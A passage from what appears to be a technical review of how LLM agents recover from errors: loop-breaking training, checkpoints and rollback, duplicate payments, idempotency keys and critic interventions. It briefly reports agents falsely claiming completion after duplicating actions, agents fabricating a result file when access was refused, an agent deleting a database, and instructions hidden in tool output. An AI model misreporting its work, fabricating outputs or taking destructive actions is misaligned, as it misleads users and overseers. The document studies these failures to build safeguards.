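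The instruction not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repeats, but the agent completed 14 tasks with it and 10 without it. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, though the instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

Deleting the failed step was the worst option, because the model then faced the same context and made the same choice. An agent with more random sampling might do better after a clean restart. Nobody has tested these remedies on large models, which may not need the call hidden, since even Qwen3-8B repeated calls less when told in its context which call it had made.

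### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed, changes the model instead of its context. It uses the agent's own runs as training data and needs no person or second model to label them:

1. Find each step at which the agent repeated a call and got the same result. The repeated call is the rejected action, y⁻.
2. Find the first later step in that run that was neither a loop nor the same call. This is the preferred action, y⁺. If there is none, skip the example.
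3. Pair both actions with x, the context just before the repeat.
4. Train the model to favour y⁺ over y⁻ in that context.

In the run where Qwen3-8B kept searching for an unvisited server, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is the later call that marked the server as visited.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse responses. Its loss is

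L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β controls the strength of the preference (0.05 here). The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model.

The table shows results before and after training, with summaries in use throughout.

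| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

Both the preferred and the rejected action in each pair mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7% of its runs still contained a loop. When they kept the rejected actions but replaced the preferred ones with unsuitable actions, the rate was 36% to 42%. The model trained on the original pairs still repeated calls when there was a good reason to, and 69.8% of its remaining repeats returned something new.

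Between the sixth and tenth steps, 4.1% of the trained Qwen3-8B's actions were loops, compared with 22.3% before training. Shorter runs, which leave less time for loops, therefore don't explain the whole improvement.

The benefit was smaller on other kinds of tasks. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs from several environments cut its loop rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 55.2% to 27.6%, but it completed about as many tasks as before. In ScienceWorld, its loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

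### Why stopping a loop does not complete the task

An agent can learn to avoid a loop by giving up early, without learning how to get out of it. Chen and colleagues examined 250 points at which the original Qwen3-8B had looped and compared the next action before and after training. After training, the model submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%, but it still took the action that had originally broken the loop in only about 20%.

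A low loop rate doesn't show that a model completes its tasks. Qwen3-8B trained with a higher learning rate had the lowest loop rate of the models compared, at 0.7% of runs, but it took an average of 1.6 steps per task and completed only 19.3% of tasks.

Loops can also mask another problem. In Gumaan's office tasks, banning the failed text did not change the number of completed tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, an error that no rule about repeats can correct.

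A model can still fail a step after its loop has been stopped. In *RADAgent*, a system in practical use, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 30 billion parameters to run a 16-step analysis of crayfish DNA. When the model repeated an identical tool call, the harness sent a message telling it to stop using tools and summarise its work. This message stopped 12 of the 14 loops the harness detected. The step then succeeded in eight of those 12 cases and failed in four. In the part of the analysis that assembles the DNA data into a catalogue, the message stopped all three loops, but the step failed each time.

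In six cases, the agent had finished the work and the files it had to produce were in place, but it kept making tool calls until it reached its limit of 200. A harness that treated the limit as proof of failure would have repeated the whole step.

RADAgent's harness therefore inspects the output files instead of relying on the agent's own report. The check tests whether the files exist and have the right basic structure, and it caught only 39 of 87 faults that Guo and colleagues planted.

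When the check finds that the work is unfinished, the agent can restart from an earlier state. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, doing this for each flagged run recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised the share of tasks completed from 52% to 73%.

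## Checkpoints, rollback and effects that cannot be undone

An agent can restart from an earlier state only if the harness has saved a copy of that state. The copy is called a checkpoint, and returning to it is called a rollback. A rollback undoes only changes to what the checkpoint covers, and agents can also change things that no checkpoint covers.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint may contain any of three kinds of state:

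- **The agent's context:** the instructions, messages and tool results the model had in front of it at that point.
- **The local environment:** the files, and in some systems the running programs, on the machine where the agent works.
- **The position in a workflow:** a record of which steps of a larger program have finished and what they returned.

None of these includes the outside world, such as a bank's records or an email already sent. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database through a request to a hosting company, so restoring the agent's context and local files would not have brought back any data.

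Restoring one kind of state without the others creates contradictions. If a harness restores only the context, the agent resumes with files changed by later steps that are no longer in its context. If it restores only the files, the context still describes edits that no longer exist. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database.

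Restoring a workflow to a checkpoint can also repeat work. LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a documentation page for the widely used agent framework LangGraph, warns that steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results but later steps run again, including requests to other services. If one of those later steps sent an email, resuming may send another.

Some workflow software avoids repeats by requiring steps to be deterministic, so that the same input gives the same result. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which connects LangGraph to a system for running workflows, requires this of any step that runs directly inside the workflow. Calls to a language model are not deterministic, so they should run in a separate kind of step with its own retry rules.

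Coding agents' checkpoints cannot undo every change, even on the user's own computer. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, it restores only edits made with its own file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, restoring the checkpoint does not bring the file back. Restoring also leaves most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) in place and skips files that are links to other files. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide for developers describes the same limit for shell commands, as does *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the guide for CodeBuddy, a rival coding agent.

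### AgentRewind, step by step

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores the context and the files together. It works as follows:

1. **Record.** After every model call and tool call, the system saves the agent's working folder in a separate version-control store. It pairs each saved folder with the context at the same moment, so the two always match.
2. **Decide.** The agent has a tool for listing earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. It can use the tool whenever it judges that the current attempt is stuck.
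3. **Choose.** The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note to its earlier self, covering what it tried, which assumptions proved false and what to try instead.
4. **Restore.** The system stops the run, returns the files to their saved state and rebuilds the context from its log. It doesn't run the earlier tool calls again, so their effects don't happen twice.
5. **Continue.** The system adds the note to the restored context, along with notes from any earlier rollbacks, and the model chooses its next action.

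In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. With AgentRewind, the agent rolled back to just before it built the catalogue, kept the repairs and finished the task. An agent without rollback tried to recreate the damaged files, but its versions did not match the originals. A third agent started over after each failure, losing its repairs, and had not finished after 26 restarts.

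The main test used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built for it. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| What happened after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent carried on, and a second model reviewed every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent started over with a record of its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
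| The agent could use AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between AgentRewind and starting over was not statistically clear. AgentRewind's advantage was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 completed 83.1% of 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by carrying on, a difference of four tasks.

A paired test gives cleaner evidence that rollback helps agents that are already stuck. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and continued each one twice from the same state, once with rollback and once without. Agents completed 30% of the tasks with rollback and 8% without it.

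Partial rollback could be worse than none. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the MettleBench tasks when it carried on without rollback, but only 43.9% when the system restored the context and left the files as they were. When the system restored the files but not the context, it completed 65.9%, slightly more than without rollback. When the system restored both but withheld the note, it completed 51.2%. Without the note, the model may repeat its mistake, as small models did when retrying from a clean context. This result fits Wang and colleagues' judgement that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only a minority of the failed runs they studied.

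AgentRewind probably does better on MettleBench than it would in ordinary work, because many of the tasks involve operations that the agent's ordinary tools cannot undo, and after each failed submission the agent receives feedback on which requirement it has not met. Outside the benchmark, an agent often has no such signal that it should go back. It is also unclear how much AgentRewind costs to run, because Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens and measured the length of runs instead of their price.

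### What to remember from an abandoned attempt

A note from an abandoned attempt can mislead the agent after a rollback if it mixes facts that still hold with statements that are no longer true. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later returns to a checkpoint from before it opened the drawer. "The key is in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now wrong.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) introduces Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a method that separates the agent's memory from the state restored by a rollback. The memory holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the latest one failed. It deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

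RIR also takes the decision to roll back away from the acting agent. The agent can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent has not noticed a problem. The interval until the next inspection is

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

where ρ is the reviewer's rating of urgency from 0 to 1. The main experiments used a range of 4 to 8 steps. An urgency of 0.8 gives L = 4.8, so the next review comes after five steps.

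To choose a checkpoint, the model first identifies the part of the run that probably caused the failure. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that part at which the obstacle is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

In one household task, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a soap bottle in a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The rollback undid the move, but the memory kept a list of what the agent had seen in three cabinets, so the agent did not search them again. It went to a countertop it had not yet visited, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

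The same memory can preserve a mistake. In another task, DeepSeek-V3 had to clean a cloth, but it first picked up a hand towel and could hold only one object. Every attempt to pick up something else returned "Nothing happens", and the memory recorded that the cloth could not be used. A later rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, but it picked up the towel again, and the memory still listed the cloth as unusable. The agent ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

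Yu and colleagues compared RIR with ReAct, which is a standard agent with no recovery method, and with two earlier methods, Reflexion and GA-Rollback. Reflexion starts a second attempt with notes on the first, and GA-Rollback returns to an earlier state when it detects a bad step. The table gives average success across household tasks, science experiments and general research questions.

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
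|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, so being able to roll back does not help by itself. In the science experiments, GA-Rollback averaged about three rollbacks per task and RIR averaged about one.

A further test with DeepSeek-V3 on the science experiments measured the contributions of memory and rollback separately. The model completed 67.9% of these tasks with no recovery method.

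| Version | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Extra model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory without rollback | 70.5% | 36.5 | 8.1 |
| Rollback without memory | 69.4% | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| Both | 76.8% | 42.4 | 9.9 |

Rollback therefore added about six percentage points to what memory achieved alone, but it took six more steps and nearly two more model calls. With Qwen3-14B, it added less than three points. Most of the extra calls come from reviewing the run, which the agent does even if it never rolls back.

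The two studies used different tasks and models, so these success rates do not show whether RIR is better than AgentRewind. Both studies indicate that an agent needs a restored environment and some memory of the failure.

In two of RIR's three test environments, the harness restored a checkpoint by resetting the simulation and repeating the agent's earlier actions. Repeating actions is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but in the real world it could make the same purchase twice.

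### A payment made twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment. For example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The model writes a transfer request with a new reference number, and the bank sends the money.
3. The agent contacts another service to confirm receipt. The reply is malformed and the run crashes.
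4. The harness restores the checkpoint. The context now contains no record of the payment.
5. The model writes the transfer request again, with a different reference number.
6. The bank looks for an earlier request with that number, finds none and sends another $500.

The bank's duplicate check works as designed. The reference number serves as an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The service carries out at most one action for each key and returns the original result for any repeat. This protects against ordinary programs that send exactly the same request again. A language model writes the request again from scratch, so the repeat may differ. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output even when the harness sets it to always choose the most likely text.

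Zheng and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This is a small test of one model, but the restored context contained no information about the first payment, so even a much better model could not have detected it from that context.

They also surveyed problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Cursor and OpenHands. They counted at least 45 reports about the side effects of tool calls and found that no framework guaranteed an action would run only once. The reports cover different faults, such as CrewAI sending emails twice and Cursor's undo function reverting the work of unrelated agents. The survey shows that such problems are widespread, but not how often they occur or how many involve checkpoints.

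### Why looking before a retry is not enough

An agent can also pay twice without restoring a checkpoint. If a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the reply was lost. The obvious precaution is to check recent payments before retrying.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, used six simulated services to test whether nine models would duplicate an action after getting no reply to their request. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. They duplicated it in 0.5% of cases when it had gone through and only the reply was missing, but in 56% of cases when the original request was delayed and took effect later. The check found nothing because the first request had not yet taken effect, so the agent sent another, and both went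 through.

An agent cannot fully solve this problem, however careful it is. Li proves this by comparing a case where the original request never takes effect with one where it takes effect after a long delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, so an agent that would eventually retry in the first will also retry in the second. If the delay is longer than the agent waits, the action happens twice.

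An idempotency key removes the problem, because the agent can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets an answer. In Li's main setup, only some actions accepted a key. When every action did, the share of delayed requests that ended in a duplicate fell from 61% to 9% for the four models in that comparison. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate.

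Waiting longer before checking is a good substitute for keys only if the delay has a known limit. When delays ran up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got 84% of cases right and averaged 50 minutes per task. A harness that attached keys automatically got 94% right and took 1.5 minutes per task.

Users cannot rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. Across Li's experiments, agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

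### Returning a recorded result or starting a new branch

An idempotency key survives a restore only if the harness creates it and stores it outside the checkpoint. The harness must then distinguish retries of earlier requests from new actions that need their own keys.

ACRFence is a proposed defence that makes this decision with an effect log, a permanent record of every irreversible tool call that a rollback does not erase. After a restore, it compares each new call with the log:

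- If the call means the same as an earlier one and only details such as the reference number or time have changed, the system returns the recorded result without running the call.
- If the call differs in substance, such as a new amount or recipient, the system blocks it and shows the agent the earlier record. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch.
- If the call relies on an approval that the agent has already used, the system warns the agent before it makes the call.

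In the payment example, the agent would receive the original confirmation and Bob would have $500. If it tried to pay Carol instead, it would first learn that Bob already had the money.

Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested this defence. It relies on a second language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing, and that model could match calls that differ or miss calls that are equivalent. For example, a user might want to pay Bob in two equal instalments, and the model could misclassify the second as a duplicate and suppress it.

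In ACRFence, "replay" means returning the recorded result, but in LangGraph it means running the later steps again. A developer who confuses the two could build an agent that makes the duplicate payment the log should prevent.

### Old approvals after a restore

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, the agent deletes it, and the harness then restores a checkpoint taken between the approval and the deletion. The approval looks unused again, and the agent might apply it to a different customer.

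Whether this works depends on the service that receives the approval. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one. That list must not be rolled back either. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and other secrets, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after Vault's own database was restored.

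After a rollback, LangGraph pauses for a new answer from the person only if the approval step comes after the checkpoint. Otherwise, the earlier answer stays in force. An authorisation gate should therefore check each approval against a current record and ignore the copy in the agent's restored context.

The problem extends beyond rollback, since any stored permission can outlast the user's wishes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

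### Compensating for what has already happened

If an outside service has no checkpoints, a new action may be able to offset the old one, which is called compensation. For example, a refund compensates for a payment, and restoring a row compensates for its deletion.

Planarian automates this for databases. It places a program between the agent and the database, which handles each change as follows:

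1. Save the current values of the rows that the request will change or delete.
2. Run the request.
3. Record which rows the request added.
4. On a rollback, apply the compensating changes in reverse order.

The database treats the first three steps as a single operation, so a change cannot go through without the information needed to undo it. The order of compensation also matters. Suppose an agent changes a stock count from 10 to 8 and then from 8 to 5. Undoing the later change first restores 8 and then the original 10, while undoing the earlier change first would restore 10 and then 8, leaving the wrong count.

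Planarian coordinates these changes with checkpoints of the local files and running programs, so it would restore the database and the local report from the earlier example together. It keeps the agent's context and adds a message explaining what the rollback restored and what earlier attempts led to. AgentRewind's results suggest that keeping the old context may reduce success, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

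The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a customer bought the last item between the agent's change and the rollback, restoring the old stock count would erase that sale.

Planarian rejects any request it cannot compensate for, and its prototype handles only SQL databases. An agent could not send emails under this rule. A harness could instead hold an email until the agent has finished and checked the rest of the task, but the email still cannot be undone once sent.

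Even successful compensation does not undo every effect of an action. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice. The customer may also have paid an overdraft fee, which the refund would not cover.

### Where to put checkpoints and what they cost

Checkpoints need not slow an agent down much. Planarian copies only what has changed since the last checkpoint, mostly while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. On nine system administration tasks, saving a checkpoint after every tool call added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for a method that made full copies. On 16 software configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3%, compared with 59% for full copies. Managing a remote database as well added 3%. Guo and colleagues measured these times by rerunning recorded tool calls and model delays, so the figures exclude any extra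 time the model would spend reasoning about when to roll back.

Saving a checkpoint after every tool call is therefore practical in many settings, and when checkpoints are further apart, rolling back can discard good work. Claude Code saves one per user prompt, so if an agent works for an hour on a single prompt, it can't be rolled back to a point within that hour. By default, LangGraph treats a nested workflow as a single step, so returning to it means rerunning the whole workflow, but developers can turn on separate checkpoints inside it.

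For irreversible actions, where checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are. If the latest checkpoint comes just before a payment, an agent that crashes after paying will resume from before the payment and pay again. If the harness saves another checkpoint, including the bank's reply, as soon as the reply arrives, the agent can resume after the payment. A crash can still happen in the short time after the bank has paid and before the harness has saved the reply. To prevent a second payment in that case, the harness has to save the idempotency key before sending the request and use the same key for any retry.

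## Choosing what to do after an error

A recovery policy is the rule for choosing how to respond to an error. The possible responses are to wait, retry, verify, replan, roll back, replace the agent, ask a person or stop. Waiting can mean pausing until a service recovers, or letting the agent continue, since agents often correct their own errors within a few steps.

### Matching the response to the error

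*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls by the action that should follow. The agent should repeat the call if a server is briefly unavailable, correct the argument if it is empty, and stop and tell the user if the service refuses access. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response. The table extends this approach to errors that are not failed calls.

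| Error | Suitable response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | Wait, then retry the same call | Abandoning a tool that will soon work |
| Bad arguments | Correct them and call again | Retrying unchanged |
| False belief | Verify the belief, then replan, or roll back with a note about the mistake | Replanning from the same context |
| Missing permission | Ask a person, or stop and report | Looking for another way in |
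| Irreversible action with an unknown outcome | Retry with the same idempotency key, or verify and ask a person if doubt remains | Retrying without a key |
| Irreversible action that was wrong | Stop, compensate if possible and tell the user | Restoring only the agent's context |

The error message may not show which row applies. A timeout looks like a temporary fault even when a payment has gone through. When Li tested software that automatically retried timeouts and server errors, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

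Asking a person can work better than an unreliable check. In Li's tests, when a service gave the agent no way to look up whether an action had taken effect, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could look it up, they usually did so instead of asking, and duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that had no idempotency key. The simulated operator knew what had happened and always answered within 15 simulated minutes. A real operator might not know, or might take longer to answer.

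Replacing the agent makes sense when another model has different weaknesses. Duan and colleagues tested three models on desktop tasks, and in 52.9% of the tasks where at least one model corrected all its errors, only one did. However, a replacement that inherits the old context may also inherit a false belief. Most models in Dokme and colleagues' study also rarely repaired another agent's error without a plan.

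### When to intervene

An intervention can rescue a failing run or spoil a good one. Let p be the chance that the run will fail if left alone, r the chance that an intervention rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded.

Without an intervention, the chance of success is 1 − p. With one, it is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − d)

The intervention therefore changes the chance of success by

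pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when

p > d/(d + r)

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6. If the run has a 50% chance of failing, intervening lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points. If it has an 80% chance of failing, intervening raises its chance of success by 10 points. The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to r, so halving the damage lowers it as much as doubling the rescues does, to about 0.43.

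Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for a whole system in *The Intervention Paradox*. They run an agent on a set of tasks with and without a critic, a second model that predicts failure and interrupts the agent. In their notation, p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and d is the share of successes that become failures.

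These definitions take into account when the critic intervenes. A critic that doesn't interrupt good runs lowers d, and therefore the threshold. To apply the condition to a single run when an alarm goes off, a developer needs values of r and d from runs that the harness interrupted.

### An accurate critic that did not help

The critic in Vasudev and colleagues' study was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on steps from successful and failed runs. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means it would give a random example from a failed run a higher risk score than a random example from a successful run 94% of the time.

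When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities. The table shows the success rate of the agent on its own, then the best result from these four versions.

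| Agent | HotPotQA (factual questions) | GAIA (research and tool use) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version did not improve results on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only statistically clear gain was 2.8 points in ALFWorld for Qwen3-8B, which failed almost every task there on its own and so had few successes to lose.

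On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" to a question about a Cantonese slang term. After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling that the question required. For MiniMax-M2.1, repeated interruptions used up its steps, and the share of its HotPotQA runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

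Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to correction, and that the critic's accuracy matters less. Their results only partly support this. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B got 58 right alone, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It therefore repeatedly interrupted the agent on at least 36 questions that the agent could answer alone. A critic with a high AUROC can still do this, because AUROC measures how well it ranks examples, not how often it raises false alarms at the chosen threshold. The reported AUROC also came from only 21 tasks.

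If the critic had interrupted only the runs that would fail, the HotPotQA results would have improved by 4.0 to 7.7 points. False alarms turned this possible gain into a loss for two of the three agents. The possible gain was small because the agents had limited ability to use the correction. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, assuming a perfect judge, but running a task twice is unsuitable if both runs could send the same payment.

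On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0% when the critic could intervene only after step five and 51.0% when it could intervene at any time. In ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit of intervening, so a rule against early intervention would not suit every task.

### Estimating the threshold from a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate p, r and d. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate was therefore above the threshold of about 82%, which correctly predicted that intervention would help.

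The formula must agree with the result on the pilot's own tasks because it only counts rescues and disruptions, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. It would be more useful to test whether the estimates predict results on new tasks. The estimate of d is also uncertain because the agent succeeded alone on only about one in ten pilot tasks.

The estimates may not carry over to a different kind of task. Pooling HotPotQA and GAIA gives failure-rate thresholds of about 56% for Qwen3-8B and 38% for GLM-4.7. Both agents failed GAIA tasks more often than that, so the formula predicts that intervention would help them, but intervention lowered their scores. A developer should therefore run the pilot on the tasks the agent will do, and repeat it after changing the model or the intervention.

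### Predicting whether an error will last

A policy could avoid some harmful interruptions by predicting which errors the agent will correct unaided. Duan and colleagues developed ReCoF for this purpose:

1. ReCoF receives the task goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. These include the agent's reasoning, actions and any screenshots.
2. Classifiers trained on earlier errors estimate from the text and images whether the agent will recover.
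3. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, separately judges how hard this error will be for the agent to correct.
4. A final formula combines the predictions. The weight it gives each classifier depends on the language model's judgement, and it also takes into account which model the agent uses.

Duan and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. It gives equal weight to errors that last and errors the agent corrects. They compared ReCoF with five other methods, including asking GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction.

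| Agent's model | Best other method | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% |

The average relative improvement was 9.02%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by only 1.3 points, less than the variation between repeated fits of ReCoF. The test contained 238 errors across all three models.

About 70% of the errors that ReCoF flagged as likely to last did last. Suppose again that an intervention fixes 20% of lasting errors and prevents the agent from correcting 30% of the others. About 45% of the desktop errors in the dataset lasted. Intervening on every desktop error would therefore leave about 7 fewer errors corrected per 100 interventions than never intervening. Intervening only on those that ReCoF flagged would leave about 5 more corrected.

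For the two Claude models, however, simply asking GLM-5.3-Flash gave predictions of lasting errors that were about as reliable as ReCoF's. ReCoF found more of the lasting errors, 75% compared with 57% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64% compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Kimi K2.5, ReCoF also made fewer false alarms.

Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any runs, so nobody knows whether ReCoF would help agents complete more tasks. They also tested ReCoF on errors that people had already confirmed. In use, it would need a separate detector to find errors as they happen, and that detector would make mistakes.

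### How the error message reaches the model

Once the policy has chosen a response, the harness has to tell the model about it. Woo and colleagues tested how the position and wording of an error message affect the model's next action. Their main comparison used four versions:

- **Ordinary:** the error stays in the tool's result.
- **Guidance added:** the tool's result also includes a sentence such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."
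- **Failure removed:** the harness deletes the failed call and its result, then describes the failure and adds guidance in the user's message.
- **New message:** the harness keeps the failed call and puts the same description and guidance in a new user message after it.

In the ordinary version, five of the first six models tested retried after at most 37% of temporary faults. When the error was moved into the user's message, these five almost always responded correctly to temporary faults and bad arguments. Without guidance, however, this change made two models less likely to stop when access was impossible.

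Removing the failed call caused Llama models to keep going when no retry could work. In these cases, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the ordinary version, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with a new message. With the failed call removed, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 cases, even when stronger guidance included "Do not call any tool again."

The new message was not better for every model. With the two affected Llama models excluded, it performed about as well on average as removing the failure. Both versions combined the description with guidance on what to do, so the results do not show that the models could diagnose the error themselves.

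Woo and colleagues then built the new-message version into the software that runs the model, where it had to recognise and classify errors from their text. It raised success on visible errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, another benchmark of tool failures.

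Poor error classification limited the benefit. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A version that knew the exact fault scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put the guidance in the tool's result. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

The new message also helped coding agents report missing permission. When a service refused access, agents built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message. Without it, the Qwen3-8B agents reported the problem in 67% of runs and produced a made-up result file in 33%. For the Qwen3-32B agents, both figures were 50%. These results come from only six tasks per model.

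The retry guidance would be dangerous after a payment times out, because the software has no information about whether repeating the call is safe. Putting a tool's output in a user message may also make the model more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in that output.

### Naming the available alternatives

A useful error message can list what the agent may do instead. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this in TextWorld. Software checked each proposed action, and the model had at most four calls to find a solution.

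A Qwen model solved 14 of 50 games and a Llama model solved 8 when given the raw error message. When the feedback gave the location of the failure, the value found there and the valid alternatives, they solved 36 and 29. This information helped about as much in ordinary sentences as in labelled fields. Giving the location and value without the alternatives helped very little, so the list of alternatives produced most of the gain.

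More attempts did not make up for the lack of this information. On 15 of the games, raising the limit from four calls to eight with the raw message solved no more of them.

The method works only when the software can list valid choices. A game can list the moves it accepts, and a calendar can list free times, but a bank cannot work out whom the user meant to pay. A valid alternative may not be authorised, so the agent needs permission before choosing it.

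### Restarting, resuming or rolling back

When several responses could work, their costs matter too. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, compared three ways to continue after a passing fault:

- **Restart:** begin the task again and reset the tools.
- **Resume:** keep the conversation and the tools' current state, and continue with an error notice.
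- **Roll back:** return the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn, meaning the calls that serve one user message.

They measured energy per successful goal, which is the energy used by all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successful runs. A method that uses little energy per run can still score badly if it often fails.

The main test used Qwen3 30B on 30 tasks that it could reliably complete without faults. An early failure occurred at the second model or tool call, and a late one occurred about 70% of the way through. The table gives energy per successful goal in kilojoules.

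| Failure | Restart | Resume | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model failure | 1.29 | 1.70 | 1.38 |
| Early tool failure | 1.35 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| Late model failure | 1.86 | 1.29 | 1.52 |
| Late tool failure | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.45 |

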